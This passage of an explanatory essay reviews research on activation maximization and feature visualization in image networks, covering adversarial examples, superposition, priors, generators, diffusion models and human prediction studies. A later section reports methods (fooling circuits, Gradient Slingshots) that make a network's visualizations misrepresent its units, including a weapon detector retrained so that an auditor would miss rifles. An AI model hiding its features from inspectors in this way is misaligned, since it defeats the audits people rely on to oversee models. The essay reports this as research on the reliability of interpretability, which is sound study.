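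Under this explanation, a network may have learned a concept well enough to distinguish it from the alternatives, but there is no reason to expect a typical example to score highest. If shiny green patches separate peppers from every other class, adding more patches can raise the score, and nothing in the task requires a whole pepper around them.

### Many tiny changes

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed what became known as the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Take a readout that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Now change every input number by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If there are n weights with an average size of m, the readout rises by

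εmn

No single number changes by more than ε, but the total rise in the score grows with n. In the earlier example, raising each of the 10,000 coordinates by 0.0095 adds 0.0095 × 0.03 × 10,000 = 2.85 to the score. If the signs of the changes were random, their effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.03. This cancellation explains why random noise did much less harm than chosen changes in the digit tests of Szegedy and colleagues.

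Goodfellow and colleagues first tried this on logistic regression, which is linear apart from a final conversion to a probability. Their model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.25, whichever made the correct answer less likely. The digits remained readable, but the error rate rose to 99%. The same method, using the gradient in place of fixed weights, made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of digits.

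The explanation has drawn objections, however, because the deeper network is not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that pictures and their altered versions lie on different linear pieces of the networks it tested, with more breaks between pieces in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Salvatore and colleagues add that taking many small steps, with a new gradient each time, fools networks better than one large step. The small steps would have no advantage if the gradient stayed the same. These findings rule out exact linearity, but small changes could still add up if neighbouring pieces had similar slopes, and Goodfellow and colleagues did find that one network's logits changed in long, nearly straight lines as ε increased.

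*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers another explanation. As Salvatore and colleagues summarize it, the boundary between classes tilts so that it passes close to the data along directions in which the data vary little. In the two-coordinate example, the input (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the true boundary, u = 0, but only 0.32 from the readout's boundary, s = 0. The example is both linear and tilted, so the two explanations can both hold. The tilt explains why the changes to an input can change its classification, and people don't notice them because the effect is the sum of many small changes.

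Goodfellow and colleagues conclude from their results that such classifiers are a "Potemkin village", which works on natural data without having learned the true concepts. I think linearity alone can't support so strong a conclusion. The readout u + 3v does contain the concept, with a sensible weight, and it fails because of the other term.

### Patterns that people can't see

In the explanations so far, v has been useless, but a network might also respond to v because v helps with its task. Ilyas and colleagues made the best-known case for this with a simple experiment.

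Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, took CIFAR-10 training photographs and chose a random new class for each. They altered each picture very slightly until a standard network assigned it to the new class, then gave it that label. To a person, the whole training set seemed mislabelled. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The same experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet gave 87.9%.

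The new network can only have learned this from the tiny alterations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class. The alterations might also have included faint traces of visible features, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version in which every picture of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that learned from what the pictures visibly showed would then give wrong answers on the test, but the network still scored 43.7%.

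They also analysed a mathematical model that shows why training would favour such patterns. Suppose that two classes have averages of +μ and −μ, and that the coordinates vary independently within each class. The best classifier weights each coordinate by its average divided by its variance. If the averages are ±1 for u and ±0.03 for v, with variances of 1 and 0.01, the weights are

1/1 = 1 and 0.03/0.01 = 3

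That is the readout u + 3v. The difference in v between the classes is tiny, but v varies so little that the difference is worth using. Including v raises accuracy from 84.1% to 85.2%. So a network could end up with the troublesome weight on v by classifying as accurately as possible.

If this is the cause, the readout always measured whatever predicts the label, not only the human concept, and a maximized picture full of strange patterns may accurately show what it measured. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. People may also be able to make some sense of the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would give, and did better than chance on most of the adversarial images tested.

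Some adversarial examples don't exploit useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built such examples, and that networks trained on them did not learn to classify real images. Their own experiment also used small changes to photographs, so we can't infer from it how much of the static in a fully optimized picture is predictive.

The LessWrong essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes this as training being "too smart", and contrasts it with a case where training looks "too dumb". Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. The network made no errors in 10 million tests. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so some points on the spheres must be on the wrong side. The network had not learned the correct rule, which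 is to measure the distance from the centre. This is much better evidence of a missing concept than anything a network does with static, because the misclassified points belong to the spheres the network was trained on.

### Strides and pooling

Some of the fine patterns come from the way image networks shrink pictures. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the picture, and a stride of 2 means it moves two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a two-by-two grid with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. At a stride of 2, each pixel is multiplied by only one of these weights. The gradient of the summed output is then 1 for three pixels in every two-by-two block and −1 for the fourth, and this pattern repeats across the picture. At a stride of 1, pixels away from the edge would be multiplied by all four weights, and their gradient would be a uniform 2.

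Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small block, has a similar effect. The largest number gets the entire gradient and the others get none. *Feature Visualization* suggests that strides and pooling are an important part of why high-frequency patterns form, but notes that nobody fully understands these patterns.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, tested this on ResNet50. High frequencies in the gradient increased sharply at each max-pooling step, and an untrained network showed a similar trend. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the block, reduced the high frequencies. The paper also found that a gradient with its high frequencies removed predicted small changes in the output almost as well as the full gradient.

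An untrained network has no concepts, so patterns that appear in one aren't evidence of whether a trained network has learned any. These patterns do help explain which images gradient ascent finds. But they can't be the only reason maxima are unrecognizable, because the evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues used no gradient and still produced high-scoring static.

### Neurons with several meanings

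Sometimes the readout responds to more than one thing. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars. Someone who had only seen its response to cats might call it a cat neuron, then wonder why the maximized picture contained bits of car. Their label would be wrong, because the picture correctly shows what the neuron responds to. The network could still have a concept of a cat, since it may represent cats by a combination of neurons.

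One explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. If feature i has direction f_i and activation a_i, it adds

a_i (f_i · f_j)

to the reading for feature j. On natural data only a few features are active at a time, so these unwanted contributions stay small, and the network can learn an offset that cancels them. A search can activate hundreds of overlapping features slightly, all at once, until their contributions swamp the offset. This is the two-coordinate example again, with the overlaps in the role of the 10,000 small weights.

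Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in tiny networks that pass 100 features through 20 neurons. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often the features occurred in the data. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, although vulnerability dipped markedly when features shared directions in opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist these examples also reduced superposition.

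The evidence from full-size networks is less direct, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to count the active features in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. In the last group of layers, ordinary photographs activated about 126 features on average, while photographs altered by a strong attack activated about 351. One would expect this increase if the attack worked through many overlaps, but it doesn't show that the overlaps caused the errors.

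If superposition is a major cause, finding the right direction for a concept won't be enough to bring the maximum close to natural examples. Even if the network has learned the concept well and given it its own direction, that direction would still overlap with many others, and a search could use them to raise the reading.

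## How do added constraints make the images recognizable?

The usual remedy is a prior, which leaves the readout alone and restricts the search. Most versions fit the earlier formula, with a weight λ on the penalty R for unnatural pictures:

x* = argmax_x a(x) − λR(x)

When λ is 0, this is plain activation maximization, but when λ is very large, the result is whatever image R penalizes least, and the neuron has little effect on it.

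In the two-coordinate example, the choice of R matters more than its weight λ. The readout is u + 3v, where u is the concept and v is irrelevant and hardly varies in natural data. If R penalizes only size, with R = (u² + v²)/2, the maximum is at (1/λ, 3/λ). Increasing λ shrinks it, but 90% of its squared length still lies along v. If R instead scales each coordinate's penalty by its natural variance, with R = u²/2 + v²/0.02, the maximum moves to (1/λ, 0.03/λ), which lies almost entirely along u. A prior therefore helps if it penalizes changes that are rare in natural data.

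### Penalties, transformations and frequencies

Limits like the one Simonyan and colleagues used penalize only the size of pixel values, and penalizing roughness works better. The most common roughness penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the picture after every step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress static, but *Feature Visualization* notes that they also discourage real edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths a picture while preserving its edges, partly solves this.

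Another technique is to randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image before each step, so that the search maximizes the average activation over many slightly different versions of it. This favours a dog's face over static that activates the feature only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid.

A third technique changes the coordinates in which the search takes its steps. Any picture is a sum of waves of different frequencies. *Feature Visualization* adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy. In our example, this is equivalent to replacing v with w = 10v, which varies as much as u does. The readout becomes u + 0.3w, so a step that raises u by 0.1 raises w by 0.03 and v by only 0.003. Every picture keeps its score and the maxima stay where they were, so this is not really a penalty. It changes only the route the search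 takes, and therefore which local maximum it reaches. If the resulting picture looks better, that is no evidence that the highest-scoring picture does too.

These techniques worked well on older networks but less well on newer ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) averaged the frequencies in pictures made for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. The pictures had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do, a problem the researchers did not see in the older networks LeNet and VGG. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength (magnitude) of every wave at its average in ImageNet photographs. The search can change only the phases, which determine where each wave's peaks and troughs fall. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so the search still has plenty of freedom to form them.

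Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on six other classifiers. For pictures made from a ResNet, these classifiers identified the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the earlier frequency method. They also maximized the logits of the transformer FlexiViT without MACO's two random transformations, cropping and added noise. In the results below, FID is a standard measure of the distance between a set of pictures and a set of photographs, so a lower score means the pictures look more natural.

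| Search | FID | Average logit |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO with noise only | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO with neither | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Earlier frequency method, with transformations | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Earlier frequency method, without them | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Within each method, making the images more natural lowers the activation. Adding the transformations cuts MACO's logit by more than half and the older method's by almost three quarters. But a given gain in naturalness doesn't require a fixed loss of activation, since MACO beats the older method on both measures when both use transformations. A low score can just mean that the constraint was poorly designed.

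*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports much worse results for MACO. A ResNet50 assigned only 29% of the class pictures MACO made for it to the intended class. This can happen because the search raises one logit without limiting the others. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of "hartebeest" pictures that also strongly activate "impala", a similar antelope. The two evaluations of MACO used different networks and picture sizes, so their figures are hard to compare.

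VITAL adjusts a picture until each channel's activations have the same distribution as they do across a set of reference photographs, rather than maximizing them. A picture tiled with bits of pepper doesn't match because too many of its activations are high. ResNet50 classified 99.9% of the resulting pictures correctly. CLIP, which wasn't used to make them, recognized 67%, compared with 69% of real photographs and 13% of MACO's pictures. However, the reference photographs for each class were of that class, so we can learn little from VITAL's pictures about where the maximum is.

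### Learned generators

Hand-made penalties mostly correct local details, which is why they can leave pieces of pepper scattered around a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a second network, a generator G, to draw the whole picture. It turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its training had two goals: to reconstruct photographs from their activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, and to produce pictures that another network could not tell from real ones. The search then adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

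h* = argmax_h a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖

Both networks stay fixed during the search. Each change to the code alters many pixels together, and the search can reach only pictures that G can produce. The results include a single, centred table lamp with a shade and a base, which earlier methods rarely achieved.

The pictures for a class tend to look alike, and they closely resemble the nine real photographs that activate its neuron most. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every picture is a close-up of a flower or two against green, while ordinary photographs of cardoons vary much more. So with this constraint, the maximum lies near the strongest natural examples instead of in static. But human taste was also part of the prior, because the researchers chose the search settings, including λ, that gave the best-looking pictures, and they found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how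 recognizable its picture was.

### Separate pictures for separate meanings

One picture can't represent a neuron that responds to several kinds of thing. One solution, often called multifaceted visualization, sorts training photographs into clusters and starts a separate search from the average picture of each. *Feature Visualization* instead optimizes several pictures at once and penalizes similarity between them. For one neuron, the ordinary search produced the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The varied set included pictures without eyes, which suggested that the neuron detects fur. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture. However, the penalty can also add unrelated details to make the pictures differ.

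Variety in the training data also helps explain why some pictures show only part of an object. The supplement to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports the share of a class's training photographs that show the object in its standard form, such as a whole bus with its wheels and windows. Only 2% of school bus photographs and 3% of tabby cat photographs did, and the pictures generated for those classes lacked that form. The share was 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings (a kind of finch), and their pictures often had it. The researchers then moved the standard photographs of five such classes into new classes and trained another network. The pictures generated for the new classes showed whole buses and standing terriers. A picture of half a bus may therefore accurately reflect the training photographs.

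### Sampling from a tilted distribution

All these priors are stand-ins for p(x), the probability of a picture among natural ones. If we had p(x) itself, Bayes' rule would tell us how to use it. A classifier supplies p(c | x), the probability of class c given the picture, and

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) p(c | x)

Static may have a high class probability, p(c | x), but its probability as an image, p(x), is so small that the product is negligible. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) used this to reinterpret earlier methods. Each step of its search moves the image towards more probable pictures and towards a higher class probability, and adds some random noise. Plain activation maximization only moves towards a higher class probability, while adding a penalty on large pixel values amounts to assuming that p(x) is a bell curve around a blank image.

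They estimated the first change with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input, because its corrections point roughly towards more probable inputs. Their images were much more varied than those from the generator alone, but the procedure only approximated sampling. In one version, the noise was 0.00001 per step against a weight of 1 on the class term, which is far too little for true sampling and keeps the procedure close to maximization.

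For readouts other than class probabilities, we can replace p(c | x) with exp(βa(x)). This gives the tilted distribution

q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly high activations are favoured and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues explain what makes this choice principled. Suppose we want pictures whose average activation is at least m, but which otherwise differ from natural ones as little as possible. We can measure the difference by the KL divergence, KL(r‖p), which is the average of log(r/p) over pictures drawn from r. For any distribution r,

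KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β E_r[a] − log Z

where E_r[a] is the average activation under r. If that average has to be at least m, the right-hand side is smallest when E_r[a] equals m and r equals q. So the tilted distribution, with β chosen to give an average of m, reaches the required activation with the least possible departure from natural data.

In the two-coordinate example we can work out the result exactly. If u and v are normally distributed, multiplying their density by exp(β(u + 3v)) leaves their variances of 1 and 0.01 unchanged and moves each mean from 0 by β times the variance times the weight:

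mean of (u, v) = β(1 × 1, 0.01 × 3) = β(1, 0.03)

About 99.9% of the squared shift, or 1/(1 + 0.0009), lies on the concept, compared with only 10% for the maximizer of fixed length. That maximizer scores 3.16 when R = 1, and matching this score on average requires β = 2.90. The average input then has u = 2.90 and v = 0.09, just like natural inputs with that score.

A large β still produces inputs unlike any in the data. At β = 10, the average u is 10 standard deviations above the natural average, while the highest value in a million natural inputs would be about 5 above. The concept is still present, but in a more extreme form than anyone has seen. Whether people would still accept such an input as a good example depends on the concept.

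The tilt also gives enormous weight to rare inputs with very high scores. Suppose one natural input in a million is an outlier with v = 10. Its score is about 30 points higher than usual, so at β = 1 the tilt multiplies its probability by roughly e³⁰, or 10 trillion, and nearly all the samples would be such outliers. The 99.9% figure depends on v having a normal distribution, and nobody knows whether the irrelevant features of real images have one.

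Sampling from q also differs from finding its most probable picture. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody would ever see it. Zhou and colleagues give a similar result for a normal distribution in d dimensions with a variance of 1 in each. The most probable point is the centre, yet the chance of a sample falling within half of √d of it is at most exp(−9d/64). For 100 dimensions, that is less than one in a million. A penalized search looks for exactly this kind of unrepresentative peak. (Whether an AI choosing among plans would sample or maximize is a separate dispute.)

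### Diffusion models as the prior

Diffusion models are the best available approximations to p(x) for images. One way to use them is to adjust a text prompt until the resulting picture strongly activates a chosen neuron, as *DEXTER* (2025) does with Stable Diffusion. This limits the search to pictures that a short prompt can describe, which may be a poor fit for features inside a network. When Zhou and colleagues tried *DEXTER* on one such feature, it reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

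*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* studies features inside the diffusion model itself. It adds noise to match the model's noise schedule and gets its starting point by steering, which means directly changing an internal activation.

Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, samples approximately from the tilted distribution. At each step of the diffusion model's noise removal, it estimates what the finished picture will look like, computes how to raise the feature's activation in that picture, and nudges the process in that direction. Exact sampling would need a different correction at every noise level, and nobody can compute those corrections in general.

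EnergyDPS and MACO produced pictures with almost equal average activations (16.2 and 16.5) for 100 features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on the vision network DINOv3. Four people who did not know which method had made the pictures rated how clearly each set showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. EnergyDPS's better prior therefore made the pictures much clearer with almost no loss of activation.

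But Zhou and colleagues set the target only high enough to match the four ImageNet photographs with the highest activations, and EnergyDPS stops raising the activation once it passes a cap. Because this applies so little optimization pressure, the comparison doesn't show whether images with activations far above the natural range would also be clear.

Their other measurements suggest that pictures drift even within that range. For one feature, the distance between the guided samples and the model's unguided ones rose from 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2 to 64.7 at 16.2. The distance between two unguided sets was 0.3. Another feature's apparent meaning changed as its activation rose. Its pictures at low activations showed green surfaces with white lines, like a tennis court, often without a ball, but at high activations they always contained a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied.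 Someone who had named the feature "tennis court" from the low-activation pictures would think that maximizing it had lost the concept.

### Does the prior reveal the concept or supply it?

An image may be recognizable because the network had already learned the concept and the prior only removed the noise hiding it, or because the prior supplied most of what is recognizable and the network contributed little. *Feature Visualization* warns that with learned priors it may be unclear whether the network or the prior is responsible. Researchers have tested this by changing either one while keeping the other fixed.

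Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on 2,000 classes, the usual 1,000 plus an altered copy of each. In one network the altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled, in another their colour channels were swapped, and in a third they were blurred. The same generator drew whole objects for neurons representing the ordinary classes, and shuffled, miscoloured or blurry ones for the others. So the generator does not force every picture to look natural, and the neurons influence the layout. However, the first network was trained to tell whole lamps from shuffled ones, which rewarded learning the overall arrangement. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on that task, so the experiment doesn't settle whether it learns what a whole lamp looks like.

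The quality of the pictures also depends on the network's training. With the same generator, networks trained on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet gave worse pictures than one trained on all of it. The pictures were still recognizable, even though the 10% network classified only 20% of new photographs correctly, which suggests that the generator contributed a good deal. Pictures also got worse when the researchers applied the generator to GoogLeNet and a ResNet, although both are more accurate than CaffeNet, so clarity doesn't seem to depend only on how well a network has learned its concepts. The researchers suggest that the generator suits CaffeNet, on which it was trained, or that deeper networks are harder to optimize through.

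*Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) used a generator of human faces to search for images that maximize a neuron's activation. It then reversed the sign of the neuron's largest weights, a few more each time, and repeated the search. Most edits barely changed the face, but some changed it a lot. The reversed weights may not have been important to the neuron, or quite different neurons may produce much the same face. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) raises a similar problem for methods that match activations, as VITAL does. It produced organized textures from an untrained network, so some of the structure in such pictures can come from the network's architecture.

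The prior can add a lot to an image. Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces and used it to draw the same 100 features. On an automatic measure of image quality, the pictures scored 0.48, below the original 0.58 but above MACO's 0.42. Since a model trained only on faces can make arbitrary features look better than MACO can, attractive pictures are poor evidence that a network has learned a concept. In another test, they kept a feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while steering the image towards the description of a great white shark. The content of the pictures changed greatly as they increased the steering, even though the activation hardly changed.

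Optimization can also produce recognizable content without a learned generator. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and changes it to raise a chosen activation, while penalizing distance from the original. Measuring that distance in pixels produces faint patterns all over the picture, as in an adversarial example, while measuring it in the activations of an early layer produces visible changes that make sense. For example, maximizing the school bus class adds parts of a school bus to a photograph of an iguana. The bus came from neither the photograph nor an image generator, so the information about it must have come from the classifier.

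Keeping a search close to natural images doesn't guarantee that the results will contain the concept. The 2019 survey used a generator to search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches and trees with no birds. When the bird was erased from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The prior had removed the static from the generated images, and they accurately showed that the network's readout had confused birds with branches.

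In our example, a recognizable picture can rule out a readout that ignores the concept, but it can't show whether the readout also responds to static. If the readout were 3v alone, an average score of 3.16 would require v to be more than 10 standard deviations from normal, and the samples would look strange. A clear picture of the concept rules that out. If the readout were u alone, the tilted mean would be β(1, 0) instead of β(1, 0.03), and at β = 3 the two differ by less than one standard deviation of v. The constrained pictures would look almost identical, even though static can raise only one of these readouts. A good prior makes the concept visible by suppressing v, which also hides the sensitivity to static that an unconstrained search would exploit.

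## Do optimized images explain how a network handles natural ones?

A maximized image may look odd because the unit detects something odd in photographs too, or because it behaves differently on inputs far from photographs. If the unit behaves the same way on both, studying the maximized image should help people predict how it responds to photographs. Researchers have tested whether people can make these predictions, and have also compared what happens inside a network when it processes each kind of image.

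### Predicting activations from the images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) reports the first such test on units in the middle of a network, using channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine optimized images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and chose the one they thought activated it strongly. In other trials, photographs replaced the optimized images.

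With optimized images, the ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and gave their correct answers almost four seconds faster. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance. The gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 participants, who chose correctly 72% of the time with optimized images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels hand-picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

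So optimized images help people predict how a channel responds to photographs, but less than other photographs do. These images were made with the method in *Feature Visualization*, which includes priors, and plain static would presumably have helped people less. The test photographs were also extreme cases, which makes the task easier.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the main purpose of explaining a unit is to explain its behaviour on natural inputs. That justifies preferring photographs in practice, but people might still have matched the photographs by general resemblance, without learning what the channel responds to.

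Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) removed most of this advantage in a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. General resemblance was little help because both copies came from the same photograph.

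Accuracy was about 67% with optimized images, 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. Two simple rules reached 63% without reference images. One was to choose the copy that hides less of the main object, and the other was to choose the copy that hides the plainer patch. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. A square patch can't always cover exactly the part that matters, so the task may underestimate what people understood. Still, the result counts against the idea that optimized images are especially good at isolating what causes an activation.

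*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that neither larger models nor larger datasets made individual units easier for people to interpret. A higher activation also doesn't guarantee a clearer image. When Bladon and Bent repeated their search for the brain's face area, the clearest face was not the image with the highest predicted response.

### Changing the image without changing the behaviour

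In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that a unit's optimized image can have nothing to do with its response to photographs. They built such a unit, which they call a fooling circuit.

Suppose a network has a unit D that responds to donuts and a unit F that responds to feathers. Add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image, including a half-finished one. Then add three units, where k is a number larger than any activation of D or F:

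B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

For a photograph, the classifier E outputs 1, so B is 0, C equals F, and A responds to feathers. During activation maximization, E outputs 0, so C is 0, B equals D, and the search produces an image of a donut. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart because a search that starts from noise never produces anything much like a photograph along the way.

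Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet a circuit like this, so that maximizing each one produced another unit's image. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the search produce the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a unit whose weights were a copy of the painting.

Their other method, which needs no classifier, adds a term to each unit. The term is zero for photographs but dominates at the much higher activations that optimized images usually reach. With this change, optimizing each of the 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

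Someone who inspected these networks could spot the added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, got a similar effect by retraining a network's existing weights. Let q be the current image, in whatever coordinates the search uses, and let q* be the image they want the search to produce. They trained the unit so that its gradient between the usual starting noise and q* is close to γ(q* − q), where γ is a constant. A step of gradient ascent with size ε is then

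q_{i+1} = q_i + εγ(q* − q_i)

Each step closes the same fraction, εγ, of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.1, about 12% remains after 20 steps. A second training term keeps activations on photographs close to their original values, so most of the reshaping happens away from the data. The proof that the search converges covers only plain gradient ascent, but the method also worked against searches with priors.

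In one experiment, the optimized images for a ResNet-50 "wolf spider" unit began to show the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian, while the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. In another, Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector on CLIP and trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless. They then changed the optimized image for its assault rifle feature into a penguin. An auditor who relied on that image would miss the misclassification, although the feature still separated rifles from other photographs perfectly.

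Photographs revealed the manipulation, because the 100 that most strongly activated the rifle feature were mostly the same before and after it, and none showed a penguin of the target species.

The retrained unit's activation only has to increase towards the penguin along the path the search takes. Some picture of a rifle might activate the unit more, so this is better evidence about searches than about true maxima. These networks prove that good performance on photographs doesn't determine what a search will find, but because they were all built deliberately, they don't prove that ordinary training produces such a mismatch.

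### Different routes through an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unmodified GoogLeNet processes optimized images the way it processes natural ones. They made ten optimized images for each of ten ImageNet classes by maximizing the class score, then compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes.

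The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with an optimized cat as with a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Differences in the earliest layers matter little, since an image could have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat. Differences in the middle layers are more of a problem, because researchers had described some of these layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good image of a cat should share those parts with photographs of cats.

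The network was not trained on optimized images, but that alone is not enough to explain the difference. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs.

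This is the most direct evidence that the network processes optimized and natural images differently, but it covers only one network and one visualization method, and only images optimized for class scores. The measure also compares activations position by position, so an image with pieces of cat scattered across it could get a low similarity even if it activated the right channels. Some similarity in the last layers is unsurprising, because the images were optimized to activate a unit in the final layer.

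A high similarity wouldn't prove that an image is a good explanation either. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit detects only the grass. An optimized image of a cow in a field would pass the test, but anyone who concluded from it that the unit detects cows would be wrong.

Görgün and colleagues also found a separation between photographs and some optimized images late in a network. They mapped the activations in its second-to-last layer for photographs and optimized images of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five clusters, while images from the older frequency method all fell in one spot, away from every photograph. Images from another method, DeepInversion, fell in the correct clusters, even though people could hardly recognize a dog in them.

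### How much a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved theorems about what anyone could learn from a perfect visualization. They treat a unit as a function f that takes pixel values between 0 and 1 and gives an activation between 0 and 1. An observer sees the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, and has to predict f(x) for other inputs.

A guess halfway between the two activations is off by at most half their difference, (f_max − f_min)/2. The main theorem shows that no other method can guarantee a smaller error, even if the observer knows that f is a trained neural network.

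An example with a single input x shows why. Let f₁ stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise steadily to 1 at x = 1. Let f₂ rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and stay there. Both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so the observer may see the same thing for each. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so whatever the observer predicts will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. For the same reason, the observer can't be sure whether an input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

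Knowing more about the function helps less than one might expect:

| What the observer knows about f | What the two extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, is piecewise linear, or never changes direction | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No error bound below a quarter of the range |
| Its slope has a known limit | Better predictions only if the limit is low |
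| It is linear, with several inputs | Exact prediction in some cases, but nothing better than the halfway guess in others |
| It is linear, with one input | Exact prediction |

The result for linear functions depends on how we limit the input. If two pixels each range from 0 to 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0. Under these limits the maximum is at a corner, and its location reveals little about the size of each weight.

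If the limit is on the input's length instead, the maximum of a linear function points in the same direction as its weights. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where u was the concept and v was irrelevant, the readout u + 3v had its maximum of 3.16 at about (0.32, 0.95). Multiplying that input by its score gives (1, 3), which are the weights. An observer who knows that the readout is a weighted sum could therefore use this input to predict the readout's value for every natural input, even though the maximizing input is unlike any of them. The observer couldn't tell from it, however, that v hardly varies in natural data.

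These theorems describe the worst case, so they don't conflict with the 82% accuracy in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. People may guess correctly about the functions that networks typically learn, even though the same guesses would be wrong for other functions with the same extremes. Whether training on photographs tends to produce functions that people can guess correctly about is an open question.

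Simpler units may be easier to interpret. For 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues started a search from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned in the first few steps. People tended to find units with smaller turns easier to understand, with a correlation of −0.36. The researchers found no such relationship for how far the whole path strayed from a straight line.

The theorems give no reason to prefer photographs either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two functions can also have the same top photographs but behave differently on other inputs. The argument for using photographs depends on the experiments with people.

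### Explaining features by editing photographs

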